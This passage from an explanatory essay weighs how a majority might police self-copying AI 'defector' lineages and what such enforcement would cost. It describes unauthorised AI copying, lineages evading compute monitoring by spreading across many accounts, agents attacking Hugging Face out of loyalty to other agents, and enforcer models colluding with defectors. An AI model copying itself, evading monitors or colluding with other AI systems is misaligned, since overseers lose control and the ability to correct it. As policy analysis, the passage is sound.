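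Defectors would benefit as well, because threats that restrain people would do much less to restrain a superorganism. In Shulman's example, a power can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own members. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it can replace, and if it doubled every month, it would recover in less than three and a half months.

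Because its members are loyal, a superorganism could hold down its own numbers to keep its profits high, without laws against extra copies. Self-limitation would then be easy to maintain within a lineage, and the contest between lineages would depend partly on the resources each could devote to enforcement. If a majority with 99% of the world's compute devoted a tenth of it to monitoring, it would have almost ten times as many monitors as the defector has copies, assuming each uses the same amount of compute. Shulman still expected superorganisms to dominate unless a singleton controlled the competition, because countries that prohibited them would fall behind. But he thought their loyal copies would also make a singleton easier to create.

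Copies of a current AI model start with identical weights, but their instructions and experiences can lead them to act differently. They may also help the wrong group. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 partly because they were inclined to help other agents. Enforcers all built from one model might be similarly reluctant to remove a defector descended from that model, so the majority would be safer with several kinds of enforcer.

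### What enforcement would cost

Enforcers who search private machines for unauthorised copies can read whatever else is on them. They could intrude less by measuring only how much compute each account uses, but they would then miss a lineage spread thinly over thousands of accounts. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom expected better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form, and wider use of encryption to hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. Encryption that protects people from such an authority could also hide a defector.

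Mistaken removals are a problem even with accurate detectors. Suppose 100 of a million agents are defectors, and a test correctly classifies 99% of defectors and 99% of innocent agents. It will flag 99 defectors and almost 10,000 innocent agents. Retesting the flagged agents with an independent, equally accurate test would leave about 98 defectors and 100 innocent agents. If the second test takes a week, a lineage that doubles every month grows by about 18% during that time, which may be acceptable to spare thousands of businesses. If the lineage doubled every hour, there wouldn't be time for the second test.

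The greatest danger is that the enforcers misuse their power. Bostrom warned that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, people can leave a badly run state, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can learn from more successful neighbours. None of this can happen if there are no other states. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive. Bostrom thought a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

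Limiting the authority to regulating copying would help less than it seems. If AI agents do most of an economy's work, an official who can have any agent shut down as a suspected defector can also ruin a company or disable a political opponent. Requiring several independent powers to approve each removal would make such abuse harder, but would also delay action against real defectors. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising goal than a world government. Members could leave a coordination agreement if the others abused it, but a country that wanted to shelter a defector could leave too.
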